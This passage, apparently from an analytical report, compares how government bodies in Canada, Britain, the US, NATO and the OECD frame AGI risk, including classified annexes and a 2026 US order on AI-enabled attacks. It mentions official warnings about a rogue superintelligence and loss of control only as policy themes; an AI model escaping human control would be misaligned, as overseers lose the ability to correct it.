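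The best guide to which danger a document emphasises is the ministry that wrote it. In Canada, security officials discussed a rogue superintelligence at a workshop, while Policy Horizons, the general foresight centre, wrote about surveillance, AI companions and unreliable advice. Policy Horizons lent staff to run two of the workshop's discussion groups, so it knew the argument. In Britain, the science office had published scenarios about an apparent AGI before the defence ministry finished a report that barely mentioned AGI. On this subject, the Canadian workshop is much closer to the British science office than to Policy Horizons, and the British defence ministry is closer to NATO than to the science office.

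Individuals also influence official framing. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who led the Canadian workshop report, previously headed strategic foresight at the OECD and was the first author of its 2021 scenarios. Two of the plainest official warnings about loss of control therefore come partly from the same person, and without him both the OECD and Canada might appear less concerned in the table.

These comparisons rest on about twenty documents that differ in date, purpose and author, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. A fair test would compare reports from the same month by, for example, the finance, defence and science ministries of five countries.

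### What classified work might change

Some of these bodies have also produced secret analysis. The American commission received classified briefings and puts some of its findings in a classified annex when necessary. The defence committee's AGI report may also have a classified annex. The November 2026 report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has one too, and compares the models to Huawei telecoms equipment.

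In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. According to a summary of the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order also sets up classified tests of AI models. The US government may therefore know things about the best models that it cannot disclose in public documents.

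Because some government analysis is classified, the absence of AGI from a public report is weaker evidence that the government ignored it. The intelligence agencies' public threat assessment of 2026 omits AGI, but a secret version could cover it at length, and so could unpublished British or NATO papers. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the older omissions, because GPT-3 and the scaling-law paper were public and analysts could discuss them without a clearance. Classified analysis also doesn't help the many officials in education, health and employment who never see it and have to plan from what their governments publish.

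The Pentagon's committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law requires the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part, so one comparison will soon be possible.
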